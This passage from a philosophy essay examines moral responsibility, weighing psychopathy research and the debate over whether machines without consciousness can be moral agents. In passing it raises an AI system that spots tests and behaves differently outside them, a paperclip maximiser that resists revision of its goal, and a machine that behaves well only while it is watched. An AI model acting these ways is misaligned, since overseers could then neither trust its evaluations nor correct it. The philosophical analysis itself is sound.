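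Taking one attitude or the other does not show that it fits. People swear at printers, and Strawson himself noted that we sometimes treat ordinary adults objectively, for instance to avoid the strain of involvement. He thought that reactive attitudes in general are part of human life and need no justification from outside it, which makes it hard to say what would be wrong with resenting a printer. Gary Watson suggested an answer in his 1987 essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil". When we resent someone, we at least implicitly address a demand to them, which makes sense only if they could understand it. Stephen Darwall adds that whoever makes the demand must have the authority to make it.

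Watson tested this idea on the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate the hamburgers they had bought for lunch. Most readers are outraged, but many become unsure how to respond when they learn that Harris's parents beat and rejected him from early childhood. Their outrage does not simply give way to the objective attitude, because Harris seems to have known what he was rejecting. But if his childhood destroyed his ability to take moral demands seriously, it is unclear what anyone could be asking of him by condemning him.

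### Bad character without accountability

In a 1996 essay, "Two Faces of Responsibility", Watson separated two judgements that people often treat as one. Judging that an act is attributable to someone means judging that it expresses her values and the ends she has adopted, and so reveals something about her character. Holding her accountable means treating her as open to other people's demands and perhaps to punishment. Watson imagines a woman who betrays her own ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier one that would have meant more to her. Her choice may have been cowardly, and it is attributable to her, but other people are not entitled to demand that she explain herself.

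Accountability needs more than attributability because holding people accountable exposes them to treatment they would rather avoid. That seems unfair if they had no reasonable chance of meeting the demand placed on them. A man whose cruelty expresses his values could still lack that chance if he cannot see that other people's suffering gives him a reason to stop.

The philosopher David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, in a 2011 article. A person is answerable for conduct that reflects her judgement about what she had reason to do, so that others can sensibly ask her why she did it. Answerability differs from attributability because people can care about things they think they have no good reason to care about. A mother may go on loving a grown son whom she judges to be worthless, and her love reveals a good deal about her even though she could not defend it.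 Shoemaker holds that accountability instead requires the capacity to have regard for other people, which he thinks depends partly on empathy.

### The intelligent psychopath and Blair's experiment

If concern for others is separate from reasoning power, there should be people who can reason but do not care about others. Psychopaths are the usual candidates. Psychologists use the word for people who are self-centred, callous and often reckless, and usually diagnose them with the Psychopathy Checklist, twenty items that an assessor scores from an interview and the person's records. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea, compared the psychopath to someone who is colour-blind "despite his sharp intelligence". Cleckley thought that a psychopath can repeat moral words and claim to understand them without realising that he doesn't. Psychopaths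 are not generally cleverer than other people, but the argument works if only some of them are clever.

In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, James Blair argues that children learn that hitting is bad because they find the victim's distress unpleasant and come to associate the thought of hitting with that distress. A child who did not react to distress would not learn this, which is Blair's proposed explanation of psychopathy. The explanation is close to Hume's account of sympathy. Blair had tested it in 1995 with a task originally designed for children.

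*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes the task, in which researchers ask people whether various acts would be all right if someone in authority allowed them. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting or pulling hair would still be wrong. Researchers call talking in class a conventional transgression and hitting a moral one. They also ask how serious each act is and why it is wrong, and people usually say the moral transgressions are wrong because they harm the victim.

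Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten non-psychopaths, all inmates of British secure hospitals. The non-psychopaths distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. The psychopaths largely failed to, and they referred less often to the victim's welfare. They said that even the conventional transgressions would be wrong whatever the teacher said, whereas one would expect people who do not understand moral rules to treat them as conventions and say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that the psychopaths were trying to look reformed in the hope of release. Levy points out that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

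Twenty people is a very small sample, and the finding has not held up well. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, reports that Blair could not fully replicate it in a second study of adults or in a study of children. Later experiments by other researchers also failed to show that psychopaths cannot make the distinction. Larsen found that by May 2019 other publications had cited the original study 1,723 times and Blair's two follow-ups 346 and 163 times.

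### The forced-choice study

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, redesigned the task so that prisoners could not make themselves look reformed by condemning everything. They gave a list of transgressions to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and to a comparison group outside prison. Participants were told that half the acts would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and were asked to pick out which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well people did, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

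Levy objects that the new task tested something different. Blair had asked people for their own views, but on Levy's reading, Aharoni and his co-authors in effect asked them to predict what most people think. An anthropologist can correctly predict which acts a community will call taboo without believing any of them is wrong. Telling people that exactly half the items belonged on each side also made the task easier, because they could rank the acts and draw a line in the middle. According to Levy, intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, and people who scored high on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse. He thinks clever psychopaths had learned the pattern in other people's moral talk.

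Levy's objection limits what the study shows, but it does not restore Blair's original finding. The prisoners showed that they knew which acts others consider moral wrongs. Someone who knows this and harms people anyway cannot plead ignorance of what society forbids. But a psychopath might sort the whole list correctly without believing that hitting someone is wrong, and no sorting task can rule that out.

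### Knowing without caring

Other researchers have tested psychopaths with dilemmas, such as one in which a runaway train will kill five people unless you push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used dilemmas like this one, and others asked people to rank the considerations that should settle a moral question. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the ranking tests, where it was not statistically significant. The overall correlation was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. Even this may be an overestimate, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

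The dilemmas are a poor test of moral knowledge in any case. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting willingness to push the man as unusual, but a conscientious utilitarian might push him too. The meta-analysis did not cover the task Blair and Aharoni used, so it cannot settle the disagreement about that task.

Psychopathy has a clearer connection with how much people care about harm. In a separate analysis of questionnaires about moral priorities, Marshall and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm, compared with −0.07 for loyalty to one's group. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic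 prisoners were more willing than others to excuse people who hurt someone by accident. They suggested that even an unintended injury upsets a normal observer, and that psychopaths have a weaker reaction to it.

The most direct evidence of knowing what is right without caring about it comes from asking people both what is acceptable in a dilemma and what they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that students with more psychopathic traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. However, few of these students would qualify as psychopaths.

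Some evidence suggests that this separation is not complete. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews studies that measure how strongly people respond to consequences and to moral norms. In one online experiment it describes, some participants gave their own opinion of an act and others said what society would think of it. Psychopathy seemed to affect both kinds of answer, which suggests that people high in psychopathic traits may also understand society's standards somewhat differently.

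Larsen thinks researchers have misunderstood what to look for. Psychopaths have emotions, and people who have none tend to become inert. If psychopaths feel the same things as others but more weakly, they should be able to tell right from wrong, much as a short-sighted person can tell a car from a tree, and the difference should appear in how wrong they say something is. According to Larsen, nobody had tested this directly. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* reports a result that counts against his prediction. Women in prison rated the severity of moral transgressions shown in photographs, and their ratings were unrelated to their psychopathy scores.

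### Missing feeling or faulty practical reason

Some philosophers have cited psychopaths as evidence that moral judgement depends on feeling. Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths can reason about as well as others and yet fail to grasp moral rules, so morality cannot be a product of reason alone. His argument relied on Blair's experiment and is much weaker now that others have failed to confirm the result.

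Jesse Prinz's view, which Larsen discusses, does not depend on that experiment. Prinz holds that to believe murder is wrong is to be disposed to feel disapproval of it. He imagines a woman, Mary, who grows up alone without moral feelings and then reads all the great moral philosophers. She learns which acts each theory forbids, but Prinz thinks she has no moral convictions until the thought of such an act begins to disturb her. He would say the same of a psychopath who sorts a list of wrongs correctly. A rationalist will answer that what Mary reads might persuade her and change how she treats people, and that it would then be strange to deny that she believed it. The example shows that someone can know moral theory without having moral convictions, but it does not show that what is missing must be a feeling.

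Jeanette Kennett thinks that psychopaths lack a concern to act for good reasons. In a 2002 article on autism and empathy, she cites as evidence that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling but are highly conscientious. They may work out explicit rules for treating people fairly and follow them carefully. If so, moral agency cannot depend on the intuitive empathy that most people have. Blair had also found that autistic children could distinguish moral from conventional transgressions.

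Critics reply that the comparison confuses two kinds of empathy, recognising what others feel and caring about it. Autistic people often have trouble working out that someone is upset, but they generally care once they know. Psychopaths may notice distress quickly and not be troubled by it. Kennett's evidence therefore shows that a moral agent doesn't need to be good at reading other people, but not that a moral agent can do without caring about them. Psychopaths may fall short of moral agency because they lack that concern.

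Heidi Maibom's version of the rationalist reply is that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning even about their own interests. In a well-known 1987 experiment, Joseph Newman and his colleagues had prisoners play a computer card game for money, which they could stop whenever they liked. At first nine cards in ten won, but the odds got steadily worse until every card lost. Psychopaths played longer than other prisoners and lost more. When the experimenters displayed the results so far and made players wait five seconds before the next card, the difference disappeared.

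The experiment suggests that psychopaths have trouble attending to anything outside the goal they are pursuing. A rationalist can say that they overlook their victims for the same reason that they overlook their losses. But psychopaths who learned to pause and watch the odds would presumably still be callous, even if they lost less. And plenty of people gamble badly without being callous. In her contribution to *Psychopathy*, a 2018 collection edited by Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, Maibom herself warns that philosophers have overstated how far evidence about psychopaths can settle debates about reason and feeling. Real psychopaths seem to have some problems with both, so it is hard to tell which explains their callousness.

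The two sides also disagree less about optimisers than one might expect. Kennett's concept of reason includes caring whether one's ends are worth pursuing, and calculating the best means to a fixed goal does not require that. Kennett and Prinz could both say that a machine that played cards perfectly might still lack everything that matters to moral agency.

### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

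Levy thinks we should largely excuse at least some psychopaths, mainly because of limits on what they can intend. To intend harm to a person, as opposed to a creature that merely feels pain, one has to understand what is special about persons, including that they have memories and plans and can lose the future they were looking forward to. Levy cites evidence that psychopaths have difficulty remembering their own past and imagining their own future. If they poorly understand what it is to have a past and a future themselves, they will also poorly understand what they take from others. Levy concludes that when a psychopath injures a person, the act expresses no more ill will than an ordinary person's cruelty to an animal.

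The argument seems to prove too much, since cruelty to an animal can be very blameworthy. It also depends on how severe the difficulty is. Someone who forges a will or lies in wait for a witness has some idea that people make plans.

Shoemaker argues against holding psychopaths accountable by imagining aliens who live among us and believe it is immoral to walk on grass. We could learn their rule and predict when they would be angry, but we would not see what was wrong with walking on grass. If one of us took a short cut across a lawn, it would seem unfair for the aliens to resent that person as they would resent one another. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths see hurting people as we would see walking on grass, so their cruelty is attributable to them but they are not accountable for it.

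Matthew Talbert replied that psychopaths can still deserve resentment. A person who crosses a lawn does not think he is hurting anyone, but a psychopath knows that he is hurting his victim and that she objects, and he treats her objection as unimportant. T. M. Scanlon had made a similar point in 1998, writing that a rational being who cannot see the force of moral reasons can still judge that an injury to someone else is no reason against what he is doing. A shark cannot make that judgement. When someone does make it, his victim has reason to protest, whether or not the protest will affect him.

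Part of this dispute disappears if we separate Watson's two judgements. Talbert and Scanlon have a strong case that a psychopath's contempt for his victim is his own, and that people are right to think badly of him for it. Whether it is fair to demand that he feel remorse, or to punish him because he deserves it, depends on whether he could have taken the victim's suffering as a reason. The experiments give no grounds for thinking that psychopaths in general cannot take suffering as a reason. They suggest that psychopaths have weaker concern for others rather than none, which supports reducing blame in some cases but not a general exemption. American courts hold psychopaths criminally responsible, as Marshall and colleagues note, although the legal test is mostly whether an offender knew the act was wrong, and most psychopaths could pass it.

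### How much intelligence this takes

Sympathy takes the least intelligence of the abilities this view requires. You have to recognise the signs of another's pain and be moved by them, but you don't need a theory or the ability to examine your own desires. Answering to others takes more intelligence. To understand why someone resents what you did, you have to know the difference between an accident and an insult, which means thinking about what you intended and how it looked to them. You also have to take the complaint as giving you a reason, not merely as a warning of trouble.

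Children acquire these abilities gradually. Strawson observed that parents alternate between managing a young child and resenting or thanking it, and that the child becomes a full participant without crossing any clear line. The slow-witted man who is ashamed of his temper would easily qualify if he is also sorry when he learns that he has hurt someone. He does not need to be able to work out, as Kant's Karli does, what would happen to promises if everybody lied.

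Beyond that level, extra intelligence seems to improve people's knowledge of morality without making them care about it. In the forced-choice study, the more intelligent prisoners were better at picking out acts that most people condemn. A prisoner who did not care about morality could use the same knowledge to decide which acts to hide.

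## The view that a moral agent needs only the right functions, and the dispute over consciousness

The prisoners in the forced-choice study had feelings, even if some of them cared little about their victims. A machine might recognise wrongs as well as they did and feel nothing. Whether it could be a moral agent depends on whether abilities such as judging one's goals and responding to complaints require conscious experience or merely accompany it in humans.

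Functionalists say that a moral agent does not need phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that agent. On their view, a state counts as a belief, a desire or a moral concern because of what it does, whatever the being that has it is made of. Their opponents hold that a moral agent must be phenomenally conscious. Functionalists also disagree with one another about how much a moral agent must be able to do.

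### The lowest threshold

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask for less than almost anyone else. They start from what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features that somebody chooses to observe when describing a system. A doctor and an accountant, for instance, observe different features of the same hospital. Whether something is an agent depends on the level, and at the chosen level it must have three properties:

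- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive, because it turns the boiler on when the room gets cold. It is not autonomous, because it does nothing until the temperature changes. A timer that turns the heating off at eleven would arguably make it autonomous, since the clock needs no signal from the room. But the thermostat's rules would still never change, so it would not be adaptable and would not count as an agent.

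Suppose a care home replaces the thermostat with a program that records how quickly each bedroom warms up and revises its own rules. After a few weeks it starts the boiler at five on frosty mornings. The residents, who observe only temperatures and times, see a system with all three properties. An engineer who reads the code sees a fixed procedure for turning records into schedules, so at that level the rules never change. The program is therefore an agent at the residents' level but not at the engineer's.

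Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the observed features. The managers of the care home might decide that no occupied bedroom may fall below 16 degrees. The program is then morally good if everything it does respects that threshold, and evil if anything it does violates it. This is a harsh standard to apply to people, because a single lie would make someone evil if the threshold ruled out lying. The managers chose 16 degrees because old people can die of cold, but the program counts as good or evil even though it has no information about death.

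Floridi and Sanders separate whether an agent's conduct is good or evil from whether the agent is responsible for it, so they do not blame the program for a cold bedroom. They say that a moral agent may lack free will, mental states and responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality". They had already argued in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* that an act can be evil even if no sentient creature is involved.

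### Whether this changes the subject

An obvious objection is that Floridi and Sanders have given an old term a new meaning. A manager who hears that the heating program is evil learns only that a bedroom fell below 16 degrees. Unlike moral agents in the usual sense, the program cannot be answerable for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders accept that their account enlarges the class of moral agents, which they call its primary "cost". In return, they say, people can discuss the conduct of software, animals and organisations without first settling whether any of these has emotions or free will. They offer the account as a complement to the traditional approach. This reply is fair if the purpose is to monitor software, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether a machine could do wrong in the way the gunman at the river does.

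Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that the level of abstraction at which Floridi and Sanders locate morality is too artificial and too simple to describe morality as we know it. He also denies that any level is the natural one. If no level is natural, whether the heating program is a moral agent depends on who is describing it and why. It would be strange to say the same of people, since the gunman does not stop being a moral agent when a physiologist describes the muscles in his finger.

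Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects to Floridi and Sanders's idea of autonomy. She points out that tornadoes also operate without human help. Floridi and Sanders would not count a tornado as an agent, because it cannot change the physical laws that govern it, but her example still shows that this kind of independence has little to do with morality. Véliz adds that people ask whether machines are moral agents because, if they are not, someone else must take responsibility for what they do. Floridi and Sanders can agree that someone else must, since on their account the program can be the agent while its designer is responsible. But *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. If so, the program could commit an evil act, such as leaving a bedroom freezing, for which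 nobody was responsible.

### Semler's robot

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes the more ambitious claim that a being without consciousness could meet the standard requirements for moral agency, not only a reduced set. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She then imagines that engineers who can give a robot any ability except consciousness have asked some philosophers to help make it a moral agent.

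Semler means phenomenal consciousness. She agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means having information available for memory, reasoning and other mental tasks. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences, would have only access consciousness. It would snatch its hand from a hot stove and scream, but feel no pain. Semler asks whether the robot could have four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

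The robot must first be able to act, not just move. On the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. A lecturer may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Some theories define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it. Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things.

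The robot must also have moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack these concepts. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Having moral concepts probably requires at least the ability to tell moral rules from conventional ones, which Blair tried to test in psychopaths.

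Pain is the hardest concept for Semler's view, because it seems that nobody could have the concept without having been in pain. She replies that people also have a concept of pain that they apply to others. A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

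The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that the same is not true of the concept of moral wrongness. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman who carries a device that identifies colours. She can name the colour of anything she touches, but he thinks she cannot grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue is calming, and might work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. It would also be odd to say that she has no concept of red.

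### What it is to respond to a moral reason

A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against doing something. An agent is responsive to moral reasons if it can recognise them and act on them because they are moral. Semler divides this capacity into three parts.

The first is sensitivity, the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally. The second is the ability to treat those features as reasons. In Semler's example, a man called Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer path and injure nobody. Sensitivity lets him notice that the bystander matters morally, and the second ability lets him count the injury as a reason against taking the short path. A person can have one ability without the other. For example, a man who cannot read faces may know that hurting people is a reason not to do something, but still fail to notice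 that someone is hurt.

The third part is regulative control, the ability to change one's decisions as the reasons change. Someone dividing money between two people has this control if she would divide it differently after learning that one had stolen from the other.

A being can track every morally important fact and still not respond to moral reasons. A torturer watches for signs of pain more closely than most people do, and adjusts what he does in response. But he uses those signs to judge how close his victim is to confessing, so he treats the fact that something hurts as a reason to do more of it.

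The difference is harder to see when someone tracks the facts for another purpose and behaves well. Suppose the paperclip machine stops dredging whenever swimmers appear, because the police would close the works if it killed them. For years it might behave exactly like a dredger with a considerate human operator. To tell them apart, one has to ask what each would do if circumstances changed. If the police went on strike, the machine would keep dredging when swimmers appeared, while the operator would still stop. The operator would probably also stop if the noise frightened the swimmers, even if their fear didn't affect output.

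The second machine in the paperclip factory is a harder case. Its deduction for poisoning the neighbours applies whether or not anyone will find out, so it has no ulterior purpose that a change of circumstances could expose. But the deduction covers only one kind of harm, and the machine has no concept of harm with which to recognise others. It also does not understand why poisoning should count against the furnace at all. Responding to moral reasons therefore takes more than giving some moral fact a fixed weight, and Semler's requirements of moral concepts and understanding help to explain why.

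Semler argues that none of the three parts has to involve feeling. People can learn from a message, as well as from a scream, that someone is in pain. A robot that believed it was right to help a stranger, and wanted to do what was right, would be acting for a moral reason when it helped. Véliz objects that moral agents must "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler replies that people often decide against their strongest feelings, or decide when their feelings pull equally in both directions. Feelings can also mislead. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they do not feel fear or frustration.

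### Moral understanding without experience

Someone might identify moral reasons, weigh them and act on the result by looking everything up in a rulebook. Semler thinks such a person would respond to moral reasons but lack moral understanding, which involves knowing why those reasons matter and how they are connected. She spells out this understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why it is wrong to read a friend's diary can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and conclude that reading the diary would be wrong from the fact that it is private. She can also reason about a similar case, such as the friend's letters, either from the reason to the verdict or from the verdict to the reason. Semler argues that these are abilities to reason and apply concepts, and that none of them requires conscious experience.

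Many people will feel that a being that had never suffered could not really understand what is wrong with making others suffer. Semler replies that people constantly understand harms they have not experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that it matters morally whether a person is a refugee. Having been sad does not enable someone to understand depression, and a depressed person might fairly object to a friend who claimed that it did. We also think it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what its pain is like.

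All the people in these examples have experiences of some kind. Véliz requires only that a moral agent have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not that it have felt every sort of pain, so Semler's examples do not refute her view. The passport and marker examples have the same weakness. They show that a conscious being can have beliefs and desires it does not feel, but a functionalist needs to show that a being could have beliefs and desires without ever feeling anything. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents must now explain what a small amount of experience adds.

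In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis submitted in the same year, Semler distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, whom others can also hold responsible. Floridi and Sanders make a similar distinction, but Semler requires much more of both kinds of agent. She judged that the AI systems of the time were neither, because they had no mental states and so could not act intentionally.

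### Rawls's two moral powers

A similar argument starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two moral powers make someone a full and equal member of society. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth having and doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience, by which they mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

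Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that understanding and applying principles are plainly cognitive abilities. But Rawls wanted citizens to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which sounds like a requirement about what goes on inside a person. They interpret this requirement by asking why Rawls wanted it. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and will abandon them when the balance of power shifts. The good conduct of these citizens is fragile, and it would be just as fragile if warm feelings accompanied it. On this reading, to act from a principle is to be disposed to follow it in a wide range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would be advantageous, and a machine without feelings could have such a disposition.

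Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that we cannot fairly demand proof of a machine's motives when, as Kant observed, people cannot be certain even of their own. A machine might be easier to check, since researchers could test it in many situations where it would gain by cheating. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise such a test and behave differently outside it.

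Their reading explains what a stable society needs from its citizens, but is less convincing as an account of acting for the right reasons. They suggest that a machine might be reliable partly because one component monitors its proposed actions and blocks the unjust ones. A thief would also be reliably honest if a guard caught his wrist whenever he reached for a wallet, but nobody would say that he acts from a principle of honesty. One could count the guard as part of the agent, but then the agent's two parts would want different things. Reliability seems necessary for acting from a principle, but it also matters how the principle brings about the conduct.

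The second moral power seems harder to separate from feeling, because things can apparently go well or badly only for a being that feels. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that a conception of the good need not be about feelings. An artist might care about her work and be indifferent to her own happiness, and a machine might value scientific discovery in the same way. Philosophers also disagree about whether welfare consists only of experiences, and Rawls designed his account of persons so that it would not depend on such disputes. But he did this to find terms that citizens with different philosophies could share, so his leaving sentience out does not show that moral agents can do without it.

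A paperclip maximiser would lack at least part of the second power, because it pursues its goal rationally but resists any attempt to revise that goal.

### Principles of one's own

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine's principles could be its own even though someone else trained it. In their view, a person's upbringing also limits which ways of life she finds attractive, but we still think she has a conception of the good because she can revise it. They see no reason why a machine could not revise its own.

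Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a stricter test. An AI system would have ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and criticise and revise them when it found them inconsistent. A system that only follows the rules its designers imposed shows moral conformity without owning its morality. Lu compares two programs that beat human champions. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 by searching vast numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula people had designed. AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go and found moves that professional players then studied and adopted, so it is natural to say it had some insight into the game.

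AlphaGo found new ways to win but did not evaluate whether winning was worthwhile, so the comparison does not settle whether its successors could have a morality of their own. Lu requires a moral system to be able to criticise its own principles, which is closer to what Kant and Frankfurt wanted. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility would also require consciousness.

### Why praise and blame might require consciousness

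The philosopher Kenneth Himma lists many of the same abilities as Semler but thinks they require consciousness. On his account, a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to hurt innocent people on purpose. It must also see which facts make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head. And it must apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to someone.

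None of this mentions consciousness. Himma argues that moral agency requires it, because moral agents are accountable and it makes sense to hold something accountable only if it is conscious. He thinks praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame.

Semler accepts part of this. If the point of praising someone is to make them happy, there is no point in praising a robot that cannot be happy. But calling an act praiseworthy can also mean that the agent did it for a good reason and deserves credit, and Semler thinks that could be true of a robot. Similarly, people condemn dead tyrants without expecting them to feel ashamed.

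But holding someone accountable usually involves more than passing judgement. The swimmers' families would want the gunman to feel remorse. In one of Semler's examples, a zombie that has harmed someone explains why its action was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. This would satisfy victims who want only an acknowledgement and a change of conduct, but not those who want the wrongdoer to be pained by what it did, since a zombie feels nothing. Semler admits that her argument will not persuade people who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

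### Moral zombies

Véliz makes the most developed case against functionalism. She imagines moral zombies, beings that behave as we do but feel nothing. They give to charity, defend the weak, betray their friends and insult strangers, but they never feel guilt or take pleasure in saving a life. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such beings and that they could do a great deal of good and harm. But hurricanes also do harm without being moral agents, and she denies that we can coherently think of moral zombies as moral agents either.

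Véliz argues that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and that a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. She describes a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. Véliz says the robot is only following an instruction, so the woman's difficulty is not a reason for it to help. It does not want to relieve her arms, does not know what aching arms feel like, and cannot reflect on why it is good for fellow citizens to help each other. Nobody could persuade it with good reasons, and it cannot ask whether the objective its makers gave it is good.

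Most of these shortcomings have nothing to do with feeling. A zombie does whatever a human does, so it could discuss civic friendship, change its plans after hearing a good argument and question its objectives. The groceries example is therefore good evidence that a simple programmed robot is not a moral agent, but the zombie's only shortcoming is that it does not know what aching arms feel like. Véliz and Semler's disagreement is about how much that shortcoming matters.

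Shoemaker's example of aliens who forbid walking on grass suggests that consciousness might matter a lot. A zombie might understand the wrongness of causing pain no better than we would understand the aliens' rule. It would know that people forbid causing pain and scream when they feel it, but not why anyone minded.

The comparison is inexact because grass does not want anything. The zombie could observe that a person in pain wants the pain to stop and will give up things she values to end it. If the zombie can recognise her desire as a reason to help her, it understands more about pain than we understand about the aliens' rule. Véliz would say that the zombie cannot recognise this as a reason, because nothing has ever mattered to it. Semler would say that things matter to it if it has desires, including desires for other people's wellbeing. Neither can refute the other without first settling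 what it means for something to matter to a being, and the thought experiments depend on an assumed answer to that question.

Semler is right that her opponents need to explain why a moral agent must be able to feel. But everyone we know to be a moral agent is conscious, so functionalists also need to explain why they think everything else a moral agent needs could exist without feeling. Neither side has proved whether moral agency requires consciousness.

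### Agents that nobody could wrong

Some philosophers hold that moral patients must be conscious but moral agents need not be. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives that people set and cannot reflect critically on themselves. They do not rule out a future system with a limited form of moral agency but no consciousness. Such a system could do wrong but could not be wronged, because they hold that only a conscious being can be a moral patient.

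This conflicts with Haksar's view that every moral agent, except perhaps one in the weak sense, is also a moral patient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would also reject this, but for a different reason. They think a machine without feelings that had both of Rawls's moral powers would be a person with valid claims of its own, though not necessarily the same claims as a human. Two people could therefore agree that a machine is a moral agent and feels nothing, yet disagree about whether deleting it would wrong it.

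### How much intelligence each version requires

On Floridi and Sanders's account, a moral agent needs almost no intelligence, since a heating program that revises its own schedule can qualify. Semler's robot needs much more, because it must apply concepts to new cases, explain its verdicts and weigh reasons. A toddler could not do all this. The robot does not need a complete or correct moral theory, and Semler notes that even philosophers struggle to make their moral views coherent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar likewise require roughly the competence of an ordinary adult, and say that an artificial person would not have to be superintelligent.

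Requiring consciousness as well would not raise the level of intelligence that moral agency needs. Many animals can feel pain but could not follow a moral argument, so Véliz and Himma are adding a different kind of requirement. An agent without consciousness might even need more intelligence. Semler notes that feelings help people to notice moral problems and respond in time, and that a being without them might have to rely more on other ways of noticing. When a child falls into a river, most people start to help before they have thought of a reason to, whereas a robot that felt nothing would have to work out just as quickly that the child was in danger and that this mattered more than whatever it was doing.

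## Whether moral agents are themselves optimisers

A robot that weighs saving a drowning child against its current task ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, and so does a woman who drops her shopping and jumps in. If an optimiser is anything that ranks outcomes and chooses the highest-ranked one, she may be an optimiser too, and it would be a mistake to treat optimisers and moral agents as separate kinds.

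### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The main reason to take this idea seriously is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions that a person's preferences might meet:

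- Completeness: she can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which she would be indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery that gives A with that probability and C otherwise.
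- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only one set of numbers will fit, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The conditions do not restrict what she cares about, which might be paperclips, her children or keeping her word.

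### Abe's promise

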